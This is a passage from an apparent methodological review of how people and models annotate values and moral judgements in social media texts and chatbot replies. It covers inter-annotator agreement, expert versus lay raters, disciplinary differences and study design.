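A later study, *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts* (Milkova and Rudnev, 2026), tries to correct a model's errors before the model labels a whole collection. The researchers compared several models, prompts and instruction languages on non-English posts and found that the models interpreted the values differently. They repeatedly analysed the errors and revised the prompt, which brought the labels closer to the experts'. They used the recurring errors to write rules for which labels an expert should check.

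These rules can catch mistakes that all the models share, such as reading every post about health as self-improvement. But the model also learns the experts' debatable readings, which only a test with other experts and new posts would reveal.

### Labelling a model's own replies

Most of these studies used texts that people wrote. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) applies the same definitions to a model's replies, using an automated judge to label advice with the ten values. Over several rounds, the researchers compared the judge's labels with those of human annotators and corrected the definitions until agreement reached a kappa of about 0.6. Under the final definitions, advice to try something new counts as stimulation only if excitement is itself the goal, and comfort or stress relief counts as hedonism only if enjoyment is the main aim.

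These rules are useful because advice often contains such borderline cases. They also narrow the values, so a chatbot will appear less hedonistic under this definition than under one that includes comfort. Two studies that both report "hedonism" may therefore have counted different things. As with any revised codebook, the kappa is convincing only if it comes from texts that weren't used in the revision.

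#### Values without a fixed list

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, identified values in real conversations with a language model and built a hierarchy from them, without starting from Schwartz's ten. This approach can reveal values that Schwartz doesn't list separately, such as clarity or professionalism, which matter more in a chatbot's work than in most people's lives. However, it doesn't use Schwartz's circle, so it has no theory of which labels are close to each other.

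An open list also makes human checks harder. People can judge whether a model's label fits, or they can name the values in a reply before seeing the label. The first check is quick but lenient. For the Easter reply, most people would accept "family loyalty", "respect for tradition" and "consideration for others", so a high approval rate shows that the model rarely labels a reply with values it doesn't express, but not that it identifies the most important value or would give the same label again. The second check tests this better, but two people will seldom use the same words, so someone first has to decide which words mean the same. That decision can determine how high the agreement is.

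#### Psychometrics by model

Generative Psychometrics for Values, a method by Ye and colleagues (2025), uses a model to measure values drawn from a theory. It divides a text into short statements, and a specially trained model called ValueLlama labels whether each statement concerns a value and whether it supports or opposes that value. The same procedure works for a person's essay and a chatbot's replies, and it can label more text than any human panel could. It also avoids the doubtful assumption that a chatbot's answers to a questionnaire about itself describe how it behaves.

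The method assumes that ValueLlama's judgements are valid, and Chetvergov and colleagues provide an indirect test. They had ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini each label 43,165 candidates for their set of Russian texts, and the two models chose the same value for only 14,516 (34%). GPT-4.1-mini could also answer that a text expressed no value, and excluding those cases raises agreement to about 41%. Agreement was highest for texts that ValueLlama labelled power (58%) and lowest for stimulation (19%).

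Much of this material probably expressed few values, and ValueLlama may work better in English. The low agreement is still a reason for caution, because a study would have produced very different labels depending on which of the two models it used. Even if the method is called "psychometrics", finding out which model is right requires comparing its labels with people's labels or with some measure outside the text.

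#### Correlations in place of opinions

Value Portrait, a benchmark by Han and colleagues (2025), uses such an outside measure. Its items are responses from realistic conversations. People fill in a questionnaire about their own values and rate how well each response matches their thinking. If people who score high on tradition also give the Easter reply high ratings, the reply becomes a test item for tradition without an annotator having to decide which value it expresses.

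This design uses one of the annotators' biases as information. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, people's own values influenced their labels, which is a problem if the labels should describe the post. Value Portrait asks people only for their reactions, so they are respondents and need no training in the theory. It also links each response to a questionnaire that psychologists have tested in many countries.

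However, a correlation can arise for other reasons. Older people may value tradition more and also prefer a polite tone. A polite reply about tax forms would then correlate with tradition, even though the reply has nothing to do with customs. The method also doesn't solve the problem with neighbouring values. People who value tradition tend to value conformity too, so the Easter reply would probably correlate with both.

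Estimating the correlations precisely also requires many raters. With 300 people, an observed correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.31. Testing 100 responses against ten values produces 1,000 correlations, and about 50 would appear significant at the 5% level even if none were real. Repeating the ratings with new people would show which items' correlations replicate.

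The largest assumption is that agreement with a reply indicates the same value in a model as in a person. Among people, agreement with the Easter reply may indicate an attachment to tradition because it goes together with many other attitudes and habits. A model may favour the same reply because its training rewarded considerate advice, and show no preference for tradition elsewhere. Researchers can test the assumption by checking whether a model's score on the tradition items predicts how often independent coders find tradition in its advice on other subjects.

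## Moral judgement: trained coders, lay samples and philosophers

Moral judgements are about what people ought to do, unlike Schwartz's values, which are about what people want from life. Researchers disagree over who should label moral content. Some think labellers need to know the concepts. Others argue that morality is largely a matter of quick intuitions, so researchers should ask ordinary readers, and labels based on an expert's careful reasoning measure the wrong thing.

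The case for using expert annotators differs between tasks. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague who claims false expenses to pay for his mother's care, and the chatbot answers that friendship doesn't justify helping someone steal from an employer. Annotators might have to name the moral concerns in this answer, check whether its reasoning leaves out anything important, or say whether they find the advice acceptable.

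Many researchers name moral concerns using moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed. It holds that moral judgement rests on at least five sets of intuitions, each with a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. People everywhere have these intuitions but weigh them differently. In the United States, liberals emphasize care and fairness most, while conservatives give loyalty, authority and purity more weight than liberals do. The answer about the expenses puts fairness above loyalty and leaves out care for the mother. *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* (Malik, Youk and colleagues, 2025) uses a rival theory, which treats morality as a form of cooperation.

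### Thirteen students and 35,108 tweets

Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, collected tweets on seven subjects, such as Hurricane Sandy and the Black Lives Matter movement. Thirteen undergraduate research assistants trained in repeated sessions, and at least three of them marked which of the five virtues and five vices each tweet expressed, or labelled it non-moral.

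Agreement was low despite the training. Across all the labels, Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.16 for tweets about All Lives Matter to 0.38 for those about Black Lives Matter. Because most of the labels were rare, Hoover and colleagues also report an adjusted kappa and call agreement on that measure reasonably high. But for a yes/no label, the adjusted kappa is twice the proportion of agreement, minus one, so it can be high simply because coders agree that a rare label is absent, which is the problem kappa was meant to solve. In the tweets collected for research on hate speech, care had an adjusted kappa of 0.97 and an ordinary kappa of 0.10, and only 11 of the 4,961 tweets received the label by majority vote.

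The majority labels also required agreement from only half of the coders. For election tweets with four coders, 61% of these labels were chosen by only two.

Some tweets would divide any group of coders. Hoover and colleagues give the example "Everything that is going on with abortion these days is reprehensible." A secular liberal might mean an attack on women's rights, which falls under fairness, while a conservative Christian might mean abortion itself, which could fall under purity. The coders had instructions to rely on what a text makes explicit, but this tweet doesn't favor either label. The researchers deliberately ended the training before the coders fully agreed, because more discussion would only have hidden such ambiguity. Chatbot answers usually include more explanation than tweets, so they should present this problem less often.

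The researchers also trained classifiers to reproduce the labels. The best one reached an F1 score of 0.80 for separating moral from non-moral tweets, but only 0.41 for purity. A high score shows that the coders followed a pattern, but that pattern could include their mistakes. Better evidence of validity comes from an earlier study, cited by Hoover and colleagues, in which some of the same researchers used the labels from the 2015 Baltimore protests to predict violence.

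### A dictionary from the crowd

In *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)*, Hopp, Fisher and colleagues (2021) used lay readers to build a list of morally relevant words. Researchers had compiled the original dictionary themselves from thesauruses and conversations with colleagues. Hopp and colleagues object that many moral judgements are gut reactions, which experts are likely to miss when they deliberate over isolated words. They also doubt that any word has one correct moral category, because people differ in how much each moral foundation matters to them.

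A total of 557 annotators recruited through Prolific completed the task. Each read 15 randomly selected news articles, was randomly assigned one moral foundation for each article, and highlighted passages that reflected it. A word's weight for a foundation is the number of times annotators assigned that foundation highlighted the word, divided by the number of times they saw it. If people looking for care or harm saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, its weight for that foundation would be 0.8. The finished dictionary has 3,270 words, each with a weight for all five foundations.

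The task relied less on intuition than the argument for it suggests. Annotators learned about the theory and then searched for their assigned foundation, whereas ordinary readers don't go through the news looking for violations of authority. Hopp and colleagues cite differences between people as a reason to use a crowd, but the dictionary averages these out by giving each word the same weights for every reader.

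They also argue that training doesn't make coders more reliable. They base this on *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives* (2018), in which Weber, Mangus and colleagues gave groups of students different amounts of training. The students chose the most prominent moral foundation in each news article, and in the conduct of the people and organisations it mentioned. The table shows the average Cohen's kappa between pairs of students.

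| Training | Whole article | People and organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Honours seminars on the theory, with weekly practice (19 students) | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| An hour online, then weekly meetings (3 students) | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| An hour online (more than 200 students) | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Weber and colleagues conclude that training made no substantial difference. No group came close to a usable level of agreement, but the most trained group's kappa was about one and a half times the least trained group's for whole articles, and more than twice as high for people and organisations. Motivation may explain part of the difference between groups, because the most trained students were going to present their results at a conference. All the coders were students, so the study can't show whether specialists in moral psychology would do better.

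The task itself probably kept agreement low. Hoover and colleagues had found that coders agreed far less about which foundation was dominant than about whether a foundation was present. A separate yes/no question for each foundation is therefore safer for chatbot answers. Weber and colleagues switched to highlighting and call the resulting agreement acceptable, but the main article on the dictionary gives no coefficient to compare with the Twitter coders' 0.16 to 0.38.

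Hopp and colleagues tested the dictionary on 1,985 articles that the annotators had not read. As the theory predicts, the far-right outlet Breitbart scored higher on loyalty and authority, and the left-wing Huffington Post scored higher on care and fairness. The researchers also used the dictionary to predict how often people shared articles on Facebook. It explained only 2.9% of the variance, though two older dictionaries explained even less (0.8% and 0.7%). Sharing is also only an indirect sign of moral content.

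The new dictionary did no better at identifying articles about violence. Its care scores correlated at 0.36 with the topic of killing and 0.28 with wounding, compared with 0.37 and 0.40 for the original list's harm scores. Hopp and colleagues see the gap between 0.36 and 0.28 as a strength, because killing is morally more serious than wounding. But these correlations measure how well the scores identify a topic, and the original list identified wounding better.

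None of these tests isolates the effect of using lay people. The new dictionary differs from the original in its size and its graded weights, either of which could explain the better predictions. To isolate it, researchers would need to give experts the same highlighting task and build a second dictionary from their highlights. Word lists like these are also of limited use for model outputs, because they score words regardless of the argument around them. The answer about the expenses could score for loyalty because it mentions friendship, even though it argues against putting loyalty first.

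### Criteria written by philosophers

In *MoReBench* (2025), experts judge a model's reasoning instead of naming its moral concerns. In its 1,000 dilemmas, a model either advises a person or has to act by itself. The benchmark doesn't prescribe a verdict, because people can defend different conclusions. The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy. Of these, 64% had a doctorate (including law doctorates), and the others had relevant professional experience. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria for what good reasoning about the dilemmas should include or avoid.

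One dilemma concerns an AI chess tutor that gives pupils instant feedback, although their coaches worry that it hinders critical thinking. For each dilemma, an expert writes at least 20 criteria, each covering a single point. One criterion for the chess case is that the reasoning should include the risk that pupils who rely on the tutor may stop thinking for themselves and do worse in upcoming tournaments. The expert assigns each criterion to one of five dimensions and gives it a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). The tournament criterion belongs to the dimension for the logical process of connecting considerations. A second expert reviews the list and can add or edit criteria, and the research team then checks it. An automated judge decides which criteria a model's reasoning meets. GPT-5-mini's reasoning connected reliance on the tutor to tournament results,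 but Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not.

The score is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight of all criteria. A response satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding what it describes. The table applies this rule to a short rubric with invented wording and weights.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the response do this? | Weight earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connects reliance on the tutor to worse tournament results | +3 | No | 0 |
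| Considers what the pupils themselves want | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Suggests a practical next step, such as a trial period | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Advises hiding the tutor from the pupils' parents | −3 | No | 3 |

This response earns 7 of 10 points, or 70 out of 100. Given the benchmark's actual mix of weights, an empty response would score about 10, because it commits none of the faults.

A chess coach with no training in philosophy could have written the criterion about tournaments. This makes it easy to apply, but a model that fails it may lack practical knowledge of chess training more than moral insight.

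To test how consistently people could apply the criteria, two experts independently graded responses from three models to 100 dilemmas. Their kappa was 0.75, far above the Twitter coders' agreement. As with the suicide-risk form in VERA-MH, the people who wrote the rubric had already made the difficult judgements. Two graders can agree that a response mentions tournaments and still disagree about whether that deserves a weight of 3. The kappa also doesn't measure whether two philosophers working separately would have written the same criteria.

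Another result suggests that the criteria would often differ. For 30 dilemmas, two groups of experts wrote high-quality reasoning of about 500 words, and their average scores were 0.53 and 0.55. *MoReBench* describes a scale from 0 to 100 but prints a formula that runs from −1 to 1, so these averages could mean that the experts met criteria carrying slightly over half of the total weight or about three quarters of it. Either way, they left out much of what other experts had thought important. The word limit and the automated judge's errors may explain part of the shortfall. Because good human reasoning also gets middling scores, such a score is weak evidence that a model reasons badly.

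The two groups argued for opposite conclusions on each dilemma, and the researchers infer from their similar average scores that the rubrics don't favour either side. The design can't support this inference. The first group received its conclusions at random, so each group would have argued for a favoured side about half the time, and the averages would be similar even if every rubric were strongly biased. A better test would compare the gap between the two essays on each dilemma with the gap between two essays that reach the same conclusion.

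Length also affects the scores, because a model that writes out more steps meets more criteria. In several families, a smaller model scored higher than the largest one, perhaps for this reason. The researchers therefore also report scores corrected for length.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), researchers asked models to write rubrics for 100 of these dilemmas, then used the benchmark's judge to check whether the models' rubrics covered each criterion in the human ones. If a criterion is missing, the model may have overlooked something, or the philosopher may have included a personal concern. Comparing two philosophers' rubrics for the same dilemma would provide a baseline for distinguishing these explanations.

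### Ratings from samples of the public

Philosophers' criteria don't show how chatbot users would receive an answer. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from different parts of the world described their background and how they wanted a language model to behave. They then rated models' answers, including some on controversial and value-laden subjects, with four models responding to each opening message. The participants gave their own views as respondents, and they included samples matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States.

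Because the dataset links each rating to a profile, researchers can examine who prefers which answer. They could check, for example, whether religious participants favour different advice about euthanasia, or whether people who ask for a neutral chatbot rate neutral answers higher. They need to compare conversations on similar topics, because if participants in one country mostly discussed politics and those in another mostly discussed family life, the topics alone could produce a difference in ratings.

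In the *DICES Dataset* (2023), many people rate the safety of the same conversation. The dataset keeps the distribution of ratings by race or ethnicity, age and gender, which makes it easier to compare how different groups judge safety. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) lists the five DICES categories as harm, bias, misinformation, politics and violations of safety policy.

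A single label can hide disagreement between groups. Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's joke about an ethnic group, and 20 of them belong to that group. Eight of the 20 call the joke unsafe, as do eight of the other 80. Only 16% object overall, so a majority vote labels the joke safe even though 40% of the raters from the targeted group call it unsafe. With 20 raters, the 95% confidence interval for that 40% runs from about 22% to 61%, so a dataset needs many ratings of each conversation to measure such differences precisely.

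The mix of raters also changes the result. If the sample had equal numbers from both groups and each group's rate of objection stayed the same, 25% of raters would call the joke unsafe. A proportional sample estimates the population's overall opinion, while a balanced one gives more weight to a minority's objections, and choosing which of these a safety label should reflect is not a statistical question.

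### The claim for expertise

The argument for expert labels is that experts know the moral concepts and so produce more valid labels. This argument is strongest when the label refers to a moral theory. *MoReBench* includes a separate set of 150 dilemmas that test whether models can reason within a given theory, such as Kant's ethics or utilitarianism. Someone who has studied Kant can often tell whether an argument follows his ethics, which a survey of the public can't settle.

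Knowing a moral theory doesn't make someone an authority on what people value. A philosopher may know several accounts of why betrayal is wrong without knowing how many people would feel betrayed by a friend who reported their expenses, and a researcher has to ask people to find out. Expertise in a theory also doesn't show that its categories are the right ones. A specialist in moral foundations and a specialist in morality as cooperation could give the answer about the expenses different labels, each correct by their own definitions.

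Philosophers have a stronger claim to judge reasoning, because they practise looking for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. A philosopher might notice that the chatbot never asked whether the user was sure about the false claims, or whether the colleague could get help with the care. Lay readers can see why such a question matters once someone has raised it. This is a good reason to let philosophers propose criteria, but a weaker one for letting them alone decide how much each counts.

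A small panel may also share an outlook. Ten of the 13 Twitter coders were at least slightly liberal. On a questionnaire about their own morals, they averaged 3.67 out of 5 for care and 1.46 for purity. Among the experts in *MoReBench*, 83% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and 74% were men. People who share an outlook can agree because they miss the same things, and a reviewer who shares it may miss them too.

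It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Weber and colleagues found that coders with similar political views agreed more often, but the coder and text characteristics they analysed together explained less than 6% of the variation in agreement. Hoover and colleagues published their coders' politics and moral values so that others could study the effect, but only three of the coders were moderate or conservative, so the effect of politics can't be separated from individual coders' habits in their data.

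### Whom a crowd represents

A larger group doesn't necessarily have a wider range of views. The final sample for the crowd-built dictionary was 69% Democrats and 22% Republicans. Hopp and colleagues describe the sample as slightly skewed to the left and report that a sensitivity analysis found no significant differences in the annotations. Still, the sample's political balance was closer to that of the 13 students than to the American public's.

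Samples that match a census, like those in PRISM, are a clear improvement. But they still include only people who take part in paid online studies, and these people may have more time or more interest in technology than others of the same age and background. English-speaking participants also can't represent the whole population of a country where most people speak another language.

Even a representative sample would only show what people think. If 70% of the public approved of a chatbot that advised the user to keep quiet about the expenses, their approval would not make the advice right or reduce the employer's loss. Large majorities have approved of practices that almost nobody defends today. Experts have been wrong too, as defenders of lay ratings can point out, and this is a reason to examine the arguments on both sides, which a rating does not record.

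Public approval matters because a company that offers a chatbot to millions of people has to choose how the chatbot answers contested moral questions, and the people affected have a claim to be heard whether or not they are right. Ratings are a limited way of hearing them, because most participants give a first reaction without considering objections.

Researchers could learn more by having ethicists and lay people judge the same model answers twice, before and after reading each other's reasons. If many lay people changed their minds after reading an objection, they had probably missed that consideration at first. Ethicists who changed their minds after reading how users would feel had probably misjudged what was at stake for those users. The reasons would need to be shown without names or titles so that nobody could simply defer to an expert.

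## Agreement between annotators from different disciplines

Psychologists and computer scientists often label model outputs together, but there is very little direct evidence on whether they read the same reply differently. The two most relevant studies, both from 2026, cover 105 chatbot responses, with two annotators trained in psychology and three in computing. Neither team set out to measure the effect of discipline.

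### One psychologist and two AI researchers

In *The Company You Keep*, Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to users who describe manipulative, self-important or callous behaviour and want approval. Psychologists call the traits behind such behaviour (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) the Dark Triad. In one scenario, a user has told their parents about their brother's risky investments and their sister's impulsive spending, and asks whether it is natural that the parents now trust the user more. Annotators decided whether each response refused to engage, reinforced the behaviour, corrected it, or was ambivalent, meaning it combined understanding with ethical concern.

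The three annotators were a postdoctoral researcher with a doctorate in psychology, a professor who works on language technology, and the master's student in AI who led the project. After reading the guidelines and practising on five responses, they independently labelled 55. Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.526.

| Pair | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Psychologist and professor | 0.623 |
| Psychologist and master's student | 0.463 |
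| Professor and master's student | 0.508 |

The psychologist and the professor agreed best, whereas the professor and the student should have if discipline were the main cause of disagreement. All three annotators chose the same label for 28 responses, and exactly two of them agreed on another 24. Judging from the kappas, the annotator who disagreed with the other two was the student in roughly 12 of those 24 cases, the psychologist in 7 and the professor in 5. Seniority would explain this pattern better than discipline, but the pattern may be due to chance, because with only 55 responses each kappa has a margin of error of about ±0.17.

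The sample also included 14 responses that the automated judge had classed as refusals, which are easy to recognise. A majority of the annotators called 13 responses refusals. If all three agreed on those, they were unanimous on only 15 of the other 42. Training in psychology is more likely to matter for these harder cases, but Henestrosa and colleagues don't report which categories divided the psychologist from the others.

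The reference was the majority label, so the psychologist's label counted only if at least one of the two AI researchers agreed with it. This is reasonable when all three annotators are equally able to judge a response. If a label depends on something only the psychologist knows, majority voting can discard the best-informed answer.

### Psychological grounding in refusals

In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tried to make models refuse dangerous requests more supportively, for example by calming the user and suggesting a helpline. A doctoral student in psychology and a business informatics student independently rated 50 answers. Half came from a model with ordinary instructions and half from the same model with instructions based on psychological interventions.

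| Criterion | Scale | Kappa between the two students |
|---|---|---|
| Points the user to outside help | Yes or no | 0.89 |
| Refuses the request | Yes or no | 0.85 |
| Fits the user's situation | 1 to 5 | 0.29 |
| Uses a recognisable psychological strategy | 1 to 5 | 0.20 |

The students agreed closely on the criteria that anyone can check by reading the text. Their agreement on the other two criteria was low, partly because it was measured with unweighted kappa on a five-point scale.

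On psychological grounding, the psychology student scored the answers an average of 0.38 points lower than the business-informatics student. This difference is inferred from comparisons with an automated judge, whose scores were the same in both comparisons and averaged 0.94 points higher than the psychology student's and 0.56 points higher than the business-informatics student's. One appendix numbers the annotators the other way round, but the discussion of the result attributes the larger gap to the psychology student. On fit with the user's situation, the two students' average scores differed by only 0.10 points.

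The psychology student gave lower grounding scores on average but probably rated some answers higher than the other student did, so strictness alone probably doesn't explain their disagreement. If the psychology student had never given the higher score, an average difference of 0.38 over 50 answers would mean that at least 31 scores (62%) were identical. Kappa could then be as low as 0.20 only if expected chance agreement were above 50%, which is improbable on a five-point scale when half the answers came from instructions designed to raise the score.

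Barmina and colleagues suggest that the human raters compared the answers with psychological theory, whereas the judge assessed whether they were reasonable responses to a short request. They note that the larger gap for the psychology student fits this explanation, but they did not test it. The student gave very low scores to some short refusals that were mainly a safety statement and a list of resources, which the judge rated highly. These low scores seem defensible, because the rubric requires a recognisable psychological strategy and a list of telephone numbers isn't obviously one. But the student had also reviewed the criteria before the rating began, and knowing the rubric well could make any rater stricter.

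The researchers used the ratings to choose one of three automated judges, and both students' scores led to the same choice despite the difference.

### Annotators of unstated background

Psychologists helped shape the rules for the benchmark *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which target chatbot behaviour that encourages unhealthy attachment, such as flattery or claims to have feelings. Members of the research group then labelled replies to check an automated judge, but the paper does not state their disciplines, so their labels can't be used to test whether discipline matters.

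Two annotators can produce quite different results on a small sample. Six people worked in three pairs, and each pair labelled a different set of 30 replies. Kappa within the pairs was 0.63, 0.70 and 0.93. In one pair, one person matched the judge on 27 replies and the other on 23, which gave kappas of 0.77 and 0.43. That gap comes from only four replies, so it would be weak evidence of an effect of training even if one annotator were a psychologist and the other a computer scientist.

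### Activists and crowdworkers

Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, had feminist and antiracist activists label 6,909 human-written tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither, then had crowdworkers on CrowdFlower label the same tweets. The activists found hate speech in about 15% of the tweets, and the majority of crowdworkers found it in about 26%.

Kappa was 0.57 among the crowdworkers but only 0.34 between their majority label and the activists' label. A lower threshold for flagging tweets among the crowdworkers cannot fully explain the low agreement with the activists. If the crowdworkers had flagged every tweet the activists flagged, with the same label, and then flagged more, kappa would have been about 0.65. The two groups must also have disagreed about which tweets were hateful, whether because the crowdworkers were careless or because they understood hate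 speech differently. On tweets where the crowdworkers were unanimous, kappa with the activists was 0.70, but those tweets were probably the clearest.

The groups also worked under different conditions. Only the activists could skip tweets they were unsure about. Waseem gave them a list of tests for recognising hate speech, but the paper does not mention whether the crowdworkers received it.

Classifiers trained on the activists' labels reached an F1 score of about 91 out of 100, compared with 86 for those trained on the crowd's. This is weak evidence that the activists' labels were better, because each classifier was tested on labels from its own source. The activists put more tweets in the "neither" category, which makes their labels easier to predict, and even the baseline scored 78 on their labels compared with 71 on the crowd's.

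Waseem treated all the activists as a single annotator to protect their privacy, so readers cannot tell from the study how far the activists agreed with one another. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) adds that this merges feminist and antiracist activists, whose identities may affect their labels in different ways.

### Discipline or person

When a study has one psychologist and one computer scientist, the difference between their average scores is

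(difference between the disciplines) + (difference between these two people)

When one person from each of two disciplines labels the same responses, the difference between their labels combines a difference between the disciplines with a difference between the two individuals. Having both people label more responses makes the estimate of the combined difference more precise but doesn't separate its parts. The individual difference can be large, since two of Jafari's psychiatrists differed by 1.69 points on one scale.

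Differences in experience can also be mistaken for differences between disciplines. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five people decided whether each of 150 texts contained moralizing speech. Agreement was highest among a project lead with more than two years' experience and two doctoral researchers with more than one year. The other two annotators were student assistants with only a few months' experience. If the experienced annotators had been linguists and the assistants computer scientists, the same result might have been attributed to discipline.

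Other studies come closer to a sound comparison by putting several people in each group. Nakamura and colleagues compared experts with students, but both groups came from political science. *Disagreeable Privacy Policies* compared different fields more directly by asking privacy experts, graduate students of law and public policy, and crowdworkers the same nine questions about companies' privacy policies. All the groups understood some areas alike, but the researchers also found mismatches between what the policies meant and what users understood.

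### A design that separates them

A study of discipline needs several annotators from each field who label the same responses with one codebook. They should come from different laboratories and have similar experience with annotation, and none should have helped write the codebook. Each score then has five sources of variance:

V = V(response) + V(discipline) + V(person within discipline) + V(discipline × response) + V(remainder)

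The interaction, V(discipline × response), measures how much the difference between disciplines varies from one response to another. For example, computer scientists might score only certain kinds of response higher than psychologists do. The remaining variance includes both an individual's unusual reading of one response and inconsistency in scoring. Researchers can separate the two by having everyone score some responses twice.

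In an invented example, two computer scientists and two psychologists rate four replies from 1 to 7 on how far each endorses a user's bad behaviour. Replies A and C open with "That's understandable."

| Reply | Computer scientist 1 | Computer scientist 2 | Psychologist 1 | Psychologist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
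| Average | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Two annotators from the same discipline always differ by one point and rank the replies identically, so their scores have a correlation of 1. Every pair from different disciplines has a correlation of 0.8. The average squared difference between two annotators' scores is 1 within disciplines and 2.5 between them.

The variation in these 16 scores divides as follows:

| Source | Share | What it means here |
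|---|---|---|
| Response | 75% | Everyone scores A and B above C and D |
| Discipline | 8.3% | Computer scientists average one point more |
| Person within discipline | 8.3% | One member of each pair always scores higher |
| Discipline × response | 8.3% | The disciplines differ on A and C but not on B and D |
| Remainder | 0% | The example leaves out random error |

The two groups' averages differ by one point, but a study with only computer scientist 2 and psychologist 1 would find no difference, and one with only computer scientist 1 and psychologist 2 would find a gap of two points. Subtracting each person's average would remove the differences in strictness but not the interaction, because the computer scientists would still rank A above B and the psychologists B above A.

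Real studies need many more annotators. Suppose annotators' average scores vary within each discipline with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With one annotator per discipline, the 95% margin of error for the difference between disciplines is at least 1.4 points, however many responses each annotator labels. With five per discipline it is about 0.6 points, and with 14 it is about 0.37, just small enough to distinguish a difference of 0.38 points, as in PSYCHOSAFE, from zero. Detecting a difference of that size 80% of the time would take about 27 annotators per discipline.

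The significance test also has to treat annotators as the units, because hundreds of responses from one psychologist describe only one psychologist. Researchers can regroup the annotators in every possible way and check how often the gap is as large as the one between the actual disciplines. With two annotators per discipline, there are only three ways to form the two pairs, so even the largest possible gap would occur by chance a third of the time. With four per discipline, there are 35 groupings, so that chance falls to 1 in 35.

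Studies should compare individual annotators when measuring agreement both within and between disciplines. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) reports higher agreement between experts and a crowd than within the crowd. The researchers attribute this difference to using the crowd's majority vote only in the comparison with experts.

Researchers can't randomly assign people to disciplines. Psychologists and computer scientists may also differ in age, gender or politics, so researchers comparing them would need to record these characteristics and recruit groups that are as similar as possible.

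### Different knowledge, meanings and standards

Once researchers have found a real gap between disciplines, they need to know its cause, because different causes call for different remedies.

Annotators may disagree because they know different things. In another scenario from Henestrosa and colleagues, a user recalls stepping on ants at about age six and asks for reassurance that this was normal curiosity. The researchers note that such behaviour can be part of typical development, but that cruelty to animals can also be an early risk marker for conduct disorder, depending on its persistence and context. An annotator who doesn't know this may see nothing for the chatbot to question. Similarly, five annotators for *JUDGEBERT* (2025) rated whether simplified legal sentences kept their meaning, and split into groups of three and two with different scoring patterns. The researchers suggest that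 expertise may have let some annotators infer context and case law. If so, the remedy is to give the others that background or have only people with it label those items, because averaging the ratings would dilute the informed answer.

Annotators may also attach different meanings to the same word. In the Dark Triad codebook, a response is "reinforcing" if it validates, normalises or approves of bad behaviour, and one listed sign is "That's understandable". A counsellor may use those words to acknowledge a feeling without approving of what the user did. A behavioural psychologist uses "reinforcement" to mean anything that makes behaviour more likely to recur, which nobody can see from a single reply. The codebook should replace the disputed term with a description, such as "states that the user's action was acceptable", and include borderline examples, because more training in either field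 would not settle the disagreement.

Annotators who share the same knowledge and definitions may still have different standards of severity. Automated judges are a clear example because researchers can have them score the same replies. In EUDAIMONIA, GPT-5.4 found more violations than Claude Opus 4.6 in every model's replies, by 2.1 to 12.8 percentage points, yet the two judges ranked the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.975). Differences in strictness matter little when the same annotators rate every model, and example replies for each point on the scale can reduce these differences. A team that needs a pass mark still has to choose a standard, since neither discipline's threshold is correct by definition.

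The variance breakdown can suggest why disciplines disagree. A difference in severity mostly appears as a steady gap between disciplines, while differences in knowledge or meaning tend to affect particular responses and so appear in the interaction between discipline and response. In EUDAIMONIA, for example, GPT-5.4 flagged 79.3% of replies for tactics that prolong a conversation, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 49.3%, a much wider gap than in their overall rates. Huang and colleagues had refined the rubric until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading, and they note that other judges may interpret the same wording differently.

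An experiment could distinguish the causes of disagreement between disciplines more reliably. Researchers could randomly give some annotators from each discipline a clearer definition, others a short note with the relevant background knowledge, and others scored examples, while the rest kept the original codebook. If the disagreement disappeared with the clearer definition, the disciplines had probably understood the term differently.

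## Models as assistants to annotators and as replacements for them

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* describes a preregistered experiment on having a model propose labels for a person to check, which looks like a safe compromise between cost and quality. The experiment involved 410 Prolific workers and more than 7,000 annotations. The main texts were 200 quotes from people in New York talking in small groups about COVID-19 and vaccination. Workers chose from 20 labels, such as "family and friends" or "mistrust or skepticism". Five people read each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

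A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4. One saw them as a plain line of text, another as a line of text that named AI as the source, and the third saw them already highlighted on the form. In the table, the F1 score and the last row are for the group that saw the plain line of text, and the other rows give the range across the three groups that saw suggestions.

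| Measure | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that a majority also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Seconds per quote | 54 | 66 to 79 |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The suggestions didn't save time, although workers who saw them had to answer an extra question about their quality. These workers felt more confident than those who saw no suggestions, and failed the comprehension checks about as often. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

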